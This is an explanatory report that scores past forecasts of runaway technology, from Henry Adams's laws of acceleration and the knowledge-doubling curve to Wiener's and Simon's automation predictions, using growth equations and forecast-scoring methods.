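# Past predictions of runaway self-accelerating technology and how they fared

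## What is a forecast of runaway technology, and how is one scored?

A forecast of runaway technology is a prediction that technical progress will start to speed itself up, until growth is faster than exponential. Serious writers have made such forecasts for more than a century. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration for the growth of human power and knowledge. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, would design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 of a singularity, the point after which greater-than-human intelligence would make the future unforeseeable. Others expected the runaway to come from automatic factories, population growth, or devices that build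 with single molecules. Several of the dates these writers gave have passed.

An industry can grow fast without running away. If it doubles its output every two years by hiring twice as many engineers, the growth ends when the hiring does. A feedback loop is a process whose output raises the rate at which more output appears, as when better steel goes into better furnaces, which make better steel. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) remark that most technologies arguably have such loops, so they set a stricter test, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. A technology passes if its progress still speeds up when every outside input, including researchers and computers, is held fixed. Traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors fall far short, because steady growth there has taken ever more research effort. Good thought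 the explosion would follow "unquestionably" once a machine could design a better one, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues disagree, because it may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

### The growth law

One equation covers most of what the forecasters had in mind, though few of them wrote it down:

dx/dt = c·x^p

Here x is the level of technology on some chosen measure, t is time in years, and c sets the pace at the start. The exponent p is the returns to research, or how much faster progress goes when more knowledge already exists. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, c·x^(p−1). The type of growth depends on whether that rate falls, stays constant or rises as x grows.

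Start with x = 1 and c = 0.05, so that growth begins at 5 percent a year in every case.

| p | First doubling | Second | Third | What the formula does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 16.6 years | 23.4 years | 33.1 years | Doubling times lengthen; growth goes on but flags |
| 1 | 13.9 years | 13.9 years | 13.9 years | Exponential growth |
| 2 | 10 years | 5 years | 2.5 years | Reaches infinity at year 20 |

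The last row is hyperbolic growth. With p = 2 the solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.05t), which goes to infinity at year 20. Any p above 1 gives such a blow-up, at year 1/(c(p − 1)), but the date depends heavily on p. At p = 1.1 the date is year 200, and the first doubling takes 13.4 years, against 13.9 for the exponential. That difference is too small to detect from one or two doublings of noisy historical data. Even with p = 2, early growth is modest. After ten years the three curves in the table are at about 1.6, 1.6 and 2.

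Not every accelerating curve reaches infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of a quantity that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continues, the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential, yet it is finite on every date. The same essay shows that growth reaches infinity on a finite date only if the time taken by each trip round the loop shrinks quickly towards zero. If designing and building a successor always takes at least, say, a month, growth may still be extremely fast, but it never becomes infinite. Progress can also be dangerously fast without a runaway. A one-off tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

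### Why real processes leave the curve

The constant c stands for everything the equation does not model (labour, money, energy, materials). The curve holds only while these stay sufficient, and the process departs from it when one of them stops growing.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modelled what happens if computers do the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. But to keep up, chip factories would have to retool in six months, then three, then six weeks. Faster thinking does not by itself speed up construction, and historically each doubling of chip performance has also required more labour and capital than the one before.

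*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the general point mathematically. In its model, the rate at which better technology expands research capacity settles at the smaller of two numbers, one for the growth of effective computing power and one for how quickly the tasks that only humans can do stop holding research back. A high value for one therefore cannot make up for a low value for the other. For example, if a tenth of a project's working time still needs people, infinitely fast machines would make the project only ten times faster, and any further progress would be limited by how fast the people work.

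The best-known case outside computing is population. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a hyperbola that reaches infinity in November 2026. But the growth rate peaked in 1970, according to Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*.

A runaway forecast should be judged by whether the acceleration took place over the period the forecaster described. It should not be marked wrong merely because nothing became infinite, since a hyperbola can describe decades of real acceleration and fail only near the end. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) compares the infinities in growth models to those in theories of gravity, where they indicate the limits within which a theory applies.

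A temporary acceleration can also be mistaken for a runaway one. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or bust* points out that when a process moves from one exponential to a steeper one, perhaps because of new investment, the transition looks hyperbolic for a while. On a logarithmic scale, where an exponential is a straight line, the transition appears as an upward curve between two straight segments. Observers need later data to distinguish it from hyperbolic growth.

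### The five marks

A forecast of runaway technology usually makes several claims, and some can be wrong while others are right. This report therefore scores each forecast separately on capability, date, mechanism, feedback loop and consequences. Each score is a hit, a partial hit, a miss or open.

Suppose an engineer predicted in 1950 that by 1975 drafting machines would draw up complete plans for new machines by looking up proven parts in a catalogue. The engineer also predicted that each machine would design a successor twice as fast as itself, so progress would run away, and that drafting offices would then be empty.

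| Mark | What it asks | What happened (invented) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the thing described now exist, whatever the date? | The machines draw complete plans | Hit |
| Date | Did it come within the stated window? | It came in 1995 | Miss |
| Mechanism | Did it come by the route described? | The machines use the catalogue but calculate most parts afresh | Partial |
| Loop | Did its output speed further progress enough to outpace a steady exponential? | People still choose and test each successor, at the old pace | Miss |
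| Consequences | Did the predicted effects on work and society follow? | Half the offices closed | Partial |

An admirer of this engineer would cite the capability and a critic would cite the date, and adding up the marks would not settle their disagreement because the marks do not count equally. The loop makes this a forecast of runaway technology, and the engineer was wrong about the loop. The forecast is therefore a false alarm, meaning that the runaway progress it predicted did not happen in the period it gave, however good the drafting machines are.

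The loop is also the hardest part to score. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* lists what runaway AI progress would require: models must keep improving themselves, each round must bring a bigger gain than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. It expects friction to prevent this, leaving progress fast but closer to linear. A real loop earns a partial if it is too weak to produce faster-than-exponential growth. The score also depends on the choice of measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating system for players, but Elo is a logarithmic scale of playing strength, so the same record is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

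Some claims are conditional, such as Good's claim that if an ultraintelligent machine exists, an explosion follows. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) class such claims separately from predictions that name a date. If the machine has not appeared by the predicted date, the date was wrong, but the claim about what the machine would do remains untested. Good's text contains no growth equation, as *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes, so any exponent attributed to him is a later interpretation.

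### Wording, open windows and famous forecasts

Scoring a forecast starts with extracting a claim that could turn out false, and vagueness often makes this difficult. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) compares a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 with a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by the same year. Anyone can check the population figure, but it is unclear whether a program that only passes IQ tests, or one that plays chess, would make the automation forecast true. Another forecast from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, and whether it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of users or millions. A vague forecast can still be scored if every reasonable reading gives the same result, so it is false if all of those readings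 are false.

Current terms have the same problem. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, identifies three uses of "recursive self-improvement": any feedback from AI to AI research, feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and fully autonomous development. The AI company Anthropic uses the third sense in *When AI builds itself* and writes that the industry has not reached that point. In the first sense, it happened some time ago. A scorer could therefore count a forecast of "recursive self-improvement by 2026" as right or wrong, depending on the definition chosen.

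Armstrong and colleagues propose scoring the most reasonable checkable version of a claim, without weakening it to protect a favourite or exaggerating it to discredit an opponent. They also warn that people misremember their own failed predictions as successes, so only the text written at the time counts, not its author's later clarifications.

Open forecasts are those whose stated window has not yet closed. A prediction made in 2005 for "by 2045" can become a hit in 2030, but it cannot become a miss before 2045. Counting only the settled forecasts before their deadlines therefore includes the early hits and none of the eventual misses. Counting everything unsettled as a failure errs the other way. The only real solution is to wait, which is slow. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock published his large study of expert political forecasts in 2005, only a few of the ten-year predictions had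 come due and none of the 25-year ones.

The worst problem may be that people remember the forecasts that make good quotations, which tend to be either uncannily right or absurdly wrong. Muehlhauser complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on such anecdotes. One solution is to choose forecasters for a reason unrelated to their accuracy and collect everything they predicted. The consultancy Arb Research did this for *The track record of futurists seems fine* with Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their fiction. It searched about a third of their nonfiction, 475 files, and graded each prediction for difficulty as well as truth, since a long list of safe predictions would otherwise look like insight. Asimov and Clarke got about half of their predictions right, and Heinlein closer to 35 percent.

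Evaluators disagree about whether that is good. The essay's verdict is in its title, while Dan Luu judges the record of futurists quite bad overall in his own evaluation, summarised in *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. A careful sample narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it. No such sample exists for Adams, von Foerster, Good and Vinge. Their forecasts are known because people kept quoting them, so the share that came true is weak evidence of how often an ordinary forecast of runaway technology does.

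### Forecasts that give odds

Suppose a writer in the 1960s said that a machine was "more likely than not" to exist by 2000, and it did not. The miss does not refute the forecast, because "more likely than not" could mean a 55 percent chance, which leaves a 45 percent chance that the machine would not exist by then.

How badly a failed forecast reflects on the forecaster depends on the probability given. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a 55 percent forecast scores 0.30 and a 95 percent forecast scores 0.90. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the first forecast is slightly worse than that and the second is much worse. Statisticians call the Brier score "proper" because forecasters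 minimise their expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

Old forecasts can rarely be scored this way, because their authors gave no numerical probabilities. "Likely" can mean very different things to different writers, and Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster who is right half the time deserves praise if they stated 50 percent confidence but blame if they stated 90 percent.

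"More likely than not" means a probability above 50 percent, which is enough to compare the forecast with another. A rival who gave the same machine a 10 percent chance by 2000 put 90 percent on what happened, while the writer put less than 50 percent on it. The miss therefore favours the rival by at least 1.8 to 1, a ratio that can be used in Bayesian updating but is only modest evidence. The miss is stronger evidence against the writer's reasons, if the writer gave any. If the date was based on a projected price for computing and the price fell on schedule, then the mistake was in the reasoning that led from cheap computing to the machine.

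Repeated misses can show that forecasters were overconfident, even though a single miss can't. If ten independent forecasts each have a better-than-even chance of coming true, the chance that all ten fail is below one in a thousand. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because ten people who extrapolate the same chart of computer speeds have in effect made one forecast.

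## Did power and knowledge grow as the early laws of acceleration said?

Henry Adams, a respected historian of the early American republic, was in his sixties when he looked for a law describing how fast history moves. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter dated 1904 in his autobiography, he extrapolated from a single measure, coal output, which he chose because people in the nineteenth century had measured their own progress by it.

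### Coal, ships and minds

Adams wrote that the world's coal output, measured by the power engines got from it, doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. By his estimate, engines improved so much over those sixty years that they ended up getting three to four times more power from each ton. The long-run series at Our World in Data, which draws on estimates by the energy historian Vaclav Smil, puts world coal use at about 360 terawatt-hours in 1840 and 5,700 in 1900, a 16-fold rise, or one doubling every fifteen years. Multiplying that by Adams's estimate of the improvement in engines gives a 48- to 64-fold rise in power. Doubling every ten years for sixty years would give a 64-fold rise, so if his estimate is right, he described those sixty years quite accurately.

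His other check is weaker. In 1905 a traveller could cross the ocean on a ship of 30,000 horsepower. Adams halved that figure seven times, once per decade, and got 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought "accuracy enough for his purposes". His arithmetic is correct, but he calculated the 1835 figure from the rule instead of taking it from an actual ship, so it can't confirm the rule.

Doubling every ten years is ordinary exponential growth. The acceleration in the 1904 law comes from earlier periods, because Adams supposed that force had taken 25 or even 50 years to double in the eighteenth century, and that progress before 1400 was almost too slow to measure. He also offered a "formula of squares", in which the force of each century is the square of the force of the century before. Doubling every ten years multiplies a quantity by 1,024 every century, while squaring turns 10 into 100,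 then 10,000, then 100 million, so the multiplier grows each century. Adams did not choose between the two rules on evidence. He wrote that any other formula would do as well, but that squares were simple and convenient.

Adams had in mind a feedback loop in which new power attracted people to the search for power, and they found more of it. By his count, the number of minds "engaged in pursuing force" rose from a few scores or hundreds in 1838 to many thousands in 1905, and they worked with far better instruments. He saw no reason for this to stop. Earlier thinkers, including John Stuart Mill, had expected a stationary period to follow the great expansion, and Adams thought they had held this false belief until they died.

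At the rate of progress since 1800, Adams wrote, every American who lived into the year 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power". Doubling every ten years would have multiplied the world's power about a thousandfold between 1900 and 2000. Primary energy use rose about tenfold, both in the world and in the United States, and American use per person rose less than threefold. Smil estimates that useful energy, which accounts for the century's better engines and lamps and is therefore closer to what Adams wanted to measure, rose roughly 25-fold. That is between four and five doublings instead of ten, so in Adams's own measure the doubling time lengthened from about ten years to more than twenty.

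Adams did better at predicting atomic power. The discovery of radium had persuaded him that power "leaped from every atom", and he was writing 38 years before the first nuclear reactor. But reactors now supply only about 4 percent of the world's primary energy. His forecast for bombs was also partly right. Thinking of anarchists in Paris, he expected bombs to double in force and number every ten years, which would have made them sixteen times as strong by the mid-1940s. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, far more than he had forecast. The largest test, in 1961, reached about 50 million tons, and the nuclear powers have since built smaller warheads.

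### The square-root calendar

Adams (1919), in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, used the formula of squares to date the phases of history. He did this in an essay, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which is dated 1 January 1909 and which his brother Brooks published the year after Henry's death. Adams borrowed from chemistry the idea that a substance such as water changes phase abruptly at a critical point, and he treated human thought as such a substance. In his account, thought passed from a long Religious Phase into a Mechanical Phase around 1600, with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes. He expected an Electric Phase and an Ethereal Phase to follow.

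Adams assumed that the speed of thought in each phase is the square of its speed in the phase before, and that each phase's length in years is the square root of the previous one's. If the Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the Electric Phase lasts √300, or 17.3 years. Adams rounded this to seventeen and a half, which took him to 1917. The Ethereal Phase then lasts √17.5, about 4.2 years, and would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". Applied backwards, the rule gives the Religious Phase a length of 300², or 90,000 years.

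The weak spot is the end date of the Mechanical Phase. Adams thought a physicist might put it at 1870, with the dynamo, or might insist on a date fifty or a hundred years after 1900. He worked out the resulting dates only for 1900 and 2000, but the others follow from the same rule.

| Mechanical Phase | Electric Phase lasts | Ethereal Phase lasts | Thought reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1870 | 16.4 years | 4.1 years | 1890 |
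| 1600–1900 | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| 1600–1950 | 18.7 years | 4.3 years | 1973 |
| 1600–2000 | 20 years | 4.5 years | 2024 or 2025 |

Adams's figures hold up when checked, including his date of "about 2025". But the 1870 boundary, which he spent a page arguing for, implies that the development of thought would have ended some eighteen years before he wrote.

A more basic fault is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit, so the predicted dates change with the unit too, which can't be true of a law of nature. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 months is 60 months, or five years. The Ethereal Phase then lasts under eight months, and thought reaches its limit in 1905. In centuries, the square root of 3 is 1.73 and the next root is 1.32, which moves the limit to about 2205.

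The rule also does not produce an end date. After the 4.2-year phase, the next phases would last 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years. Repeated square roots settle at one, so no phase would be shorter than a year and the series could go on for ever. Adams got an end date because he ran out of phases. He named the last one after the ether, the invisible medium in which physicists supposed that light travelled, and could imagine nothing beyond it except pure mathematical thought. Einstein had already shown in 1905 that physics could do without the ether, and physicists gave it up over the following decades.

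Adams was also unclear about what would happen at the limit. He allowed that the current of thought might stop flowing, leaving a long stationary period of the kind Mill had foreseen, or that people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as the change from water to vapour. These two outcomes cover a wide range of possibilities, but it is hard to find either in 1921.

Some readers now find the 2025 date impressive. An essay from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, treats Adams's curve as a real finding and says that ChatGPT arrived a few years ahead of that date. But Adams added a round hundred years only to show that they would make little difference to the length of the last phase, and adding fifty would have given 1973. The essay also repeats his claim that by any scientific standard, including horsepower and calories, the force at society's disposal was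 a thousand times greater in 1900 than in 1800. Coal use grew about 60-fold in that century, and even much better engines would have raised the increase in useful power from coal only to some hundreds. Total primary energy use, including firewood, barely more than doubled. A thousandfold rise is plausible for a few things, such as the speed of sending a message, and Adams seems to have generalised from those.

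### How literally did he mean it?

In *Henry Adams: Scientific Historian* (1952), William Jordy treated Adams's science as a serious attempt that failed through distortion and ignorance. Most biographers followed him. In *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History* (1987), Burich argued that they had missed a joke. Adams had read widely in the physics of his day and had marked passages on the limits of mechanical explanation, so he knew that physicists no longer claimed the certainty he seemed to borrow from them. He called his science "illustrative" and a "jigsaw puzzle". In 1910, he sent his fellow historians a gloomy essay on the decay of energy and told a colleague that any reaction from them would prove him wrong.

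On this reading, Adams took scientific determinism to an absurd conclusion to provoke people who believed in it. But Burich bases this case mainly on the 1910 essay and mentions the phase calendar only in passing.

Brooks Adams, who edited the 1909 essay, instead described his brother Henry as "intensely serious" about his philosophy in those years. He is not an ideal witness, because he agreed with the conclusions and called the essays unanswerable. He also admitted that he was never sure how far Henry believed his own paradoxes.

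It seems fair to hold Adams to his claim of acceleration, which the energy record contradicts, and to treat 1921 as a date that he printed without much conviction. In the 1909 essay, he introduces his calendar as a guess made "merely for the amusement of guessing". In the 1904 chapter, he writes that the exact doubling period "matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". He changes his formulas freely in both, but he always maintains that power is accelerating and that minds trained in 1900 will be no use in 2000.

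### Who said that knowledge doubles every twelve hours?

A later law of acceleration is mostly repeated without naming an author. According to the usual version, human knowledge doubled every century until 1900 and every 25 years by 1945, now doubles every year or so, and will soon double every 12 hours. Orange Pill Wiki's *Knowledge Doubling Curve* gives the standard account of its origins, from a 1981 book by Buckminster Fuller, the American designer who popularised the geodesic dome, to the computer company IBM.

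Fuller wrote about acceleration in *Critical Path*, but his main subject there was materials. He used the word "ephemeralization" for doing more and more with less and less weight, energy and time. One example is a 200-ton jet that carries more passengers across the Atlantic in a year than the 85,000-ton liner *Queen Mary*. The index entry for "Accelerating acceleration" leads to a chart of the dates when chemists isolated the elements and to a passage on data rates. The entry for "Knowledge" contains only cross-references, to headings such as "Direct experience" and "Information", and does not mention doubling, though the famous knowledge-doubling curve may still appear in the text.

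The things Fuller did measure are weak evidence for runaway growth. Chemists found about fifty elements in the nineteenth century. Fuller's chronology lists the synthesis of element 106 in 1974, and the list of known elements now ends at 118, so researchers have added twelve in half a century, using much larger machines. He also wrote that technologies grow in size to a "giant" peak and then shrink until a more economical art replaces them, which describes a series of limited curves rather than one that keeps getting steeper.

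Fuller's forecast that everyone would have a good standard of living before 2000, provided that humanity did not destroy itself in a panic, is easier to check. He was extending a curve that, by his figures, had risen from less than 1 percent of humanity in 1900 to 60 percent by 1980. In 2000 more than a quarter of the world's people were still living in extreme poverty by the World Bank's measure. Such a share often grows most slowly as it nears 100 percent, and extending the early trend ignores this.

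Another supposed source is *Information in 1985*, which the French economist Georges Anderla wrote for the OECD in 1973. It forecast the volume of scientific and technical information that libraries and computer services would have to handle. The American writer Robert Anton Wilson later credited Anderla with an estimate of the growth of all human knowledge, which counts the total in AD 1 as one unit and has it doubling by 1500, again by 1750, and then by 1900, 1950, 1960, the late 1960s and 1973. People who cite the OECD study for these figures usually rely on Wilson, and it is hard to see how a study of document flows could supply a value for the first century.

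Taken at face value, that table shows hyperbolic growth. The last doublings took ten years, then seven or eight, then five or six. If the intervals had kept shrinking in the same proportion, the number of doublings would have grown without limit some time in the 1980s, but library collections did not grow that way.

The 12-hour figure very probably comes from IBM's *The toxic terabyte* (2006), a white paper on storage, which predicts that by 2010 "the world's information base will be doubling in size every 11 hours". The sentence gives no source or calculation. It refers to digital data, much of which the rest of the paper describes as worthless and a burden to the companies that keep it. By 2013 a widely copied web article had changed 11 hours to 12 and "information base" to "knowledge", and had attributed the doubling to the growth of internet-connected devices.

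The figure is impossible even as a claim about data. International Business Times' *Computing could save us from death by data* reports that the research firm IDC estimated the world generated and copied 161 billion gigabytes in 2006. If that amount doubled every 11 hours, it would contain more bits than the Earth has atoms after 44 days. The white paper's own examples grew much more slowly. Business e-mail, for instance, was growing by 25 to 30 percent a year, a rate at which it would double in about three years.

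IDC itself expected data to grow a little more than sixfold between 2006 and 2010, or to double every year and a half. Its 2011 study, sponsored by the storage company EMC (2011), found data more than doubling every two years, with 1.8 trillion gigabytes expected that year. That was an 11-fold rise since 2006, with a doubling time of about 17 months. IBM's figure was too fast by a factor of more than a thousand. Even the IDC figures overstate the growth of knowledge, because they count copies, so a holiday film sent to thirty relatives adds thirty films to the total.

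### Price counts the journals

Derek de Solla Price, a British-born historian of science at Yale, had been carefully measuring the growth of science since the 1950s. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he reported that the number of scientific journals ever founded had grown tenfold every fifty years since the late seventeenth century, doubling every fifteen years. The numbers of papers and scientists doubled every ten to twenty years, depending on how strictly he chose which to count. The growth was fast and remarkably regular, but it was exponential and therefore not a runaway.

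Exponential growth can feel like a runaway to people living through it. Price liked to point out that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive when he wrote. That share follows from steady doubling, so it doesn't show that his era was unprecedented. If the number of scientists doubles every fifteen years and a career lasts forty-five, three doublings fit into one career, and seven-eighths of all scientists in history will be alive at any date, including 1750.

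He also doubted that the number of documents measured knowledge. He estimated that the total number of scientists grows roughly as the square of the number of good ones, so a profession that doubles every fifteen years would double its number of good scientists only every thirty.

Unlike Adams, Price expected the growth of science to slow. He calculated that if the number of scientists grew another hundredfold, there would be more scientists than people. At his doubling times, that point was less than a century away, so growth would have to level off in an S-shaped curve. He suspected that the slowdown had already begun, and that big science might be a brief interlude between centuries of small science and a new steady state.

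Sixty years later the scientific literature had not saturated. In *Growth rates of modern science* (2021), Lutz Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Rüdiger Mutz fitted growth curves to publication counts from four large databases. They found that publications had grown by 4.1 percent a year since the beginnings of modern science, doubling every 17.3 years. The rate varied by period, and the changes coincided with events such as industrialisation and the Second World War. Price's fifteen-year doubling time was close, but his suspicion that growth had begun to level off was premature, at least for papers. His deeper claim is still open, since a century from 1963 runs to 2063. One reason for the delay is that countries with little modern science in 1963, above all China, have since built a great deal of it, which each country can do only once.

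An earlier study, by Bornmann and Mutz in 2015, seemed to give more support for acceleration. It found growth of under 1 percent a year until the middle of the eighteenth century, 2 to 3 percent until the period between the world wars, and 8 to 9 percent after that. But it measured the older literature by counting the works that modern papers cite. Scientists mostly cite recent work, and papers that are no longer cited aren't counted at all, so this method undercounts older work and overstates recent growth. The later result is more reliable because it counts publications directly, and it shows no sign that the doubling time of the literature is shrinking.

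### What each idea costs

Growth in the number of papers doesn't necessarily mean growth in the number of discoveries. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb addressed this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by dividing the rate of progress by the number of researchers who produced it, a ratio they called research productivity. If a field improves at a steady percentage rate while its research staff grows tenfold, its research productivity has fallen to a tenth of what it was.

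Their best-known case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years or so, in line with Moore's law, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research on crop yields and medicine also became less productive. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth slowed, which makes research about 41 times less productive, an average decline of around 5 percent a year. To keep growth constant, the country would have to double its research effort every thirteen years.

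Adams saw the number of minds rising and inferred that power would accelerate. Bloom and colleagues found that the number of minds did rise, but progress at best held steady. In the growth law dx/dt = c·x^p, this puts p below 1, and growth stays exponential only because the outside inputs in c also grow. This strengthens Price's objection, because if steady progress needs a research force that doubles every thirteen years, progress must slow when growth in the number of researchers slows.

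Economists still dispute the finding. Thomas Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) proposes that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, in which case a falling growth rate is normal and some of the decline comes from measuring growth in percentages. But if a constant yearly gain takes 23 times the research effort, the gain per researcher has still fallen steeply. *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025) challenges the finding more directly. In it, Teresa Fort and four colleagues linked American firms to their patents over 46 years. Patents per researcher rose, high-quality patenting showed little sign of a general decline, and the link between a firm's patents and its growth stayed fairly stable. The part of growth unrelated to patents fell.

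If Fort and colleagues are right, the national figures make research look responsible for a slowdown that has other causes. But patents are an uncertain measure of ideas, since firms can file more of them for legal or commercial reasons. The chip and crop cases also do not depend on national growth figures. A stable link between ideas and growth is still far from a loop in which ideas produce more ideas ever faster, so Adams would be wrong about the century after 1900 even if the 2020 finding were badly overstated.

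### The marks

Adams's two laws need separate scores because one extrapolates from data and the other sets out a schedule. For the doubling curve, IBM's text is the fair one to score because it at least has a date.

| Mark | Adams, 1904: power doubles every ten years | Adams, 1909: phases shorten by square roots | Doubling curve: every 11 hours by 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Partial: nuclear energy exists, unlimited power does not | Miss: thought has not reached a limit | Miss: nothing doubles at that rate for long |
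| Date | Miss: about 10-fold growth by 2000, or 25-fold in useful energy, against 1,000-fold | Miss for 1921; 2025 depends on an arbitrary extra century | Miss |
| Mechanism | Partial: more researchers did find new sources of power | Miss: the ether does not exist | Partial: cheap chips did multiply data |
| Loop | Miss: doubling times lengthened | Miss | Miss: about 17 months for data, 17 years for papers |
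| Consequences | Partial: weapons outran the forecast, then levelled off | Miss: neither a standstill nor a transformation by 1921 | Partial: storing data became a real cost, but also a profitable business |

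## Did industry come to run itself, as the automation forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s expected?

Adams had expected more power, but after the Second World War forecasters turned to the control of machines, most of which still needed a person to watch them. One exception was a machine at the A. O. Smith works in Milwaukee, which engineers from all over the world visited in the early 1950s. Time magazine reported that 75 men ran the machine, which was nearly two blocks long and turned sheets of steel into 10,000 car frames a day. It was already thirty years old and made only car frames.

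The forecasters had in mind a more flexible system that combined electronic computers with feedback control. In feedback control, an instrument measures what a machine has just done and the machine corrects its next action, as a thermostat does with a furnace. This feedback holds a process steady, whereas the feedback in a runaway process keeps accelerating it. A forecaster could therefore expect feedback control in every factory without expecting growth to accelerate.

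### The factory without employees

Eric Leaver and J. J. Brown, two Canadians, published "Machines Without Men" in *Fortune* magazine in November 1946. They argued that electronic devices could already do the sensing and handling that factories employed people to do, and that manufacturers should build general-purpose machines they could rearrange when the product changed. They said such machines would never tire or ask for higher wages. Leaver and Brown set no deadline, since they thought the parts already existed. According to Time's *More Output = More Jobs*, the word "automation" dates from the same year, when Ford engineers used it at a conference.

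Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did give dates. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and in 1949 a large company asked him for advice on automatic controls. He refused and wrote instead to Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union. *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949) describes a small, cheap, fast computer that would take readings from photocells and thermometers and turn shafts to move the machinery, while other sensors checked the shafts and reported back. Skilled people would program it for each industry. Wiener wrote that this would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees", starting perhaps with the car assembly line.

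Wiener guessed that an unemployment crisis would come in ten to twenty years, between 1959 and 1969. It might come within two years if a war drew workers into the forces and made replacing them urgent. He offered to help the union either build the machines itself and keep the profits for labour, or suppress the idea altogether. In a press interview reprinted by the website Afflictor, he estimated that robot factories would take over all routine production tasks in the same ten or twenty years. In his popular 1950 book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he called the automatic machine the exact economic equivalent of slave labour, because anyone who competes with it must accept a slave's terms. He expected unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke".

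Wiener forecast a catastrophe, but he did not claim that automatic factories would improve themselves at an increasing rate. He thought manufacturers could mass-produce the controls and would install them wherever doing so was profitable.

John Diebold, an American consultant, popularized the word "automation" with his book *Automation* (1952). He thought companies should stop using machines to copy workers' movements and redesign the product and the whole process together. The electronics industry, for example, automated by switching to printed circuits, which have no wires to connect, instead of inventing a machine to wire circuits. Diebold expected this approach to bring rapid change, a much weaker claim than runaway production, and he gave no date for an economy without workers.

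Business leaders were more optimistic. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Calling All Jobs* (1954) promised both more efficient machines and more jobs by 1975. Time's *The Brain Builders* described businessmen who looked forward to computers that would run production lines, correct faulty work and ship the finished goods. It also described unions' alarm at this prospect.

### Simon's twenty years

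Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, predicted in 1957 that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985, he made the broader claim that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote that sentence alone, but it covers only what would be technologically possible. In the next sentence, Simon turns to economics and says that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, and in services that depend on meeting face to face.

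Comparative advantage depends on what each worker gives up by doing one job instead of another. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or weed four flower beds, while a person can process ten invoices or weed two beds. The machine is better at both jobs, but each bed it weeds leaves 25 invoices unprocessed, compared with only five for each bed the person weeds. The firm therefore does best with the machine in the office and the person in the garden. Simon used this reasoning to forecast that the mix of jobs would change, with fewer people in factories and clerical work.

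The argument depends on machine time being scarce. If a firm can add another machine for less than a person needs to live on, it will put machines in the garden too. The person still has a comparative advantage in weeding, but weeding no longer pays a living wage. Simon's economic forecast could therefore hold only if machines stayed fairly expensive even after they could do everything.

### Cybernation

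The psychologist Donald Michael (1962) wrote *Cybernation* for the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a Californian think tank. He coined the title word for computers joined to automatic machinery, and looked about twenty years ahead. He reported that fifty statisticians had done the tabulations for the 1960 census that took 4,100 people in 1950. He also reported that automatic lifts had displaced 40,000 operators in New York, and that chemical companies had raised output by 27 percent since 1956 while cutting production jobs by 3 percent.

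Michael predicted that by about 1982 computers outside the laboratory would match most "middle-level people" at original thinking. He expected middle managers to lose their jobs along with factory workers, many other people to do public work that the government had protected from automation, and few college graduates to understand the world they lived in. He also wrote that most routine tasks "that can be done by cybernation will be", a forecast that can hardly fail because it doesn't specify how many tasks those are.

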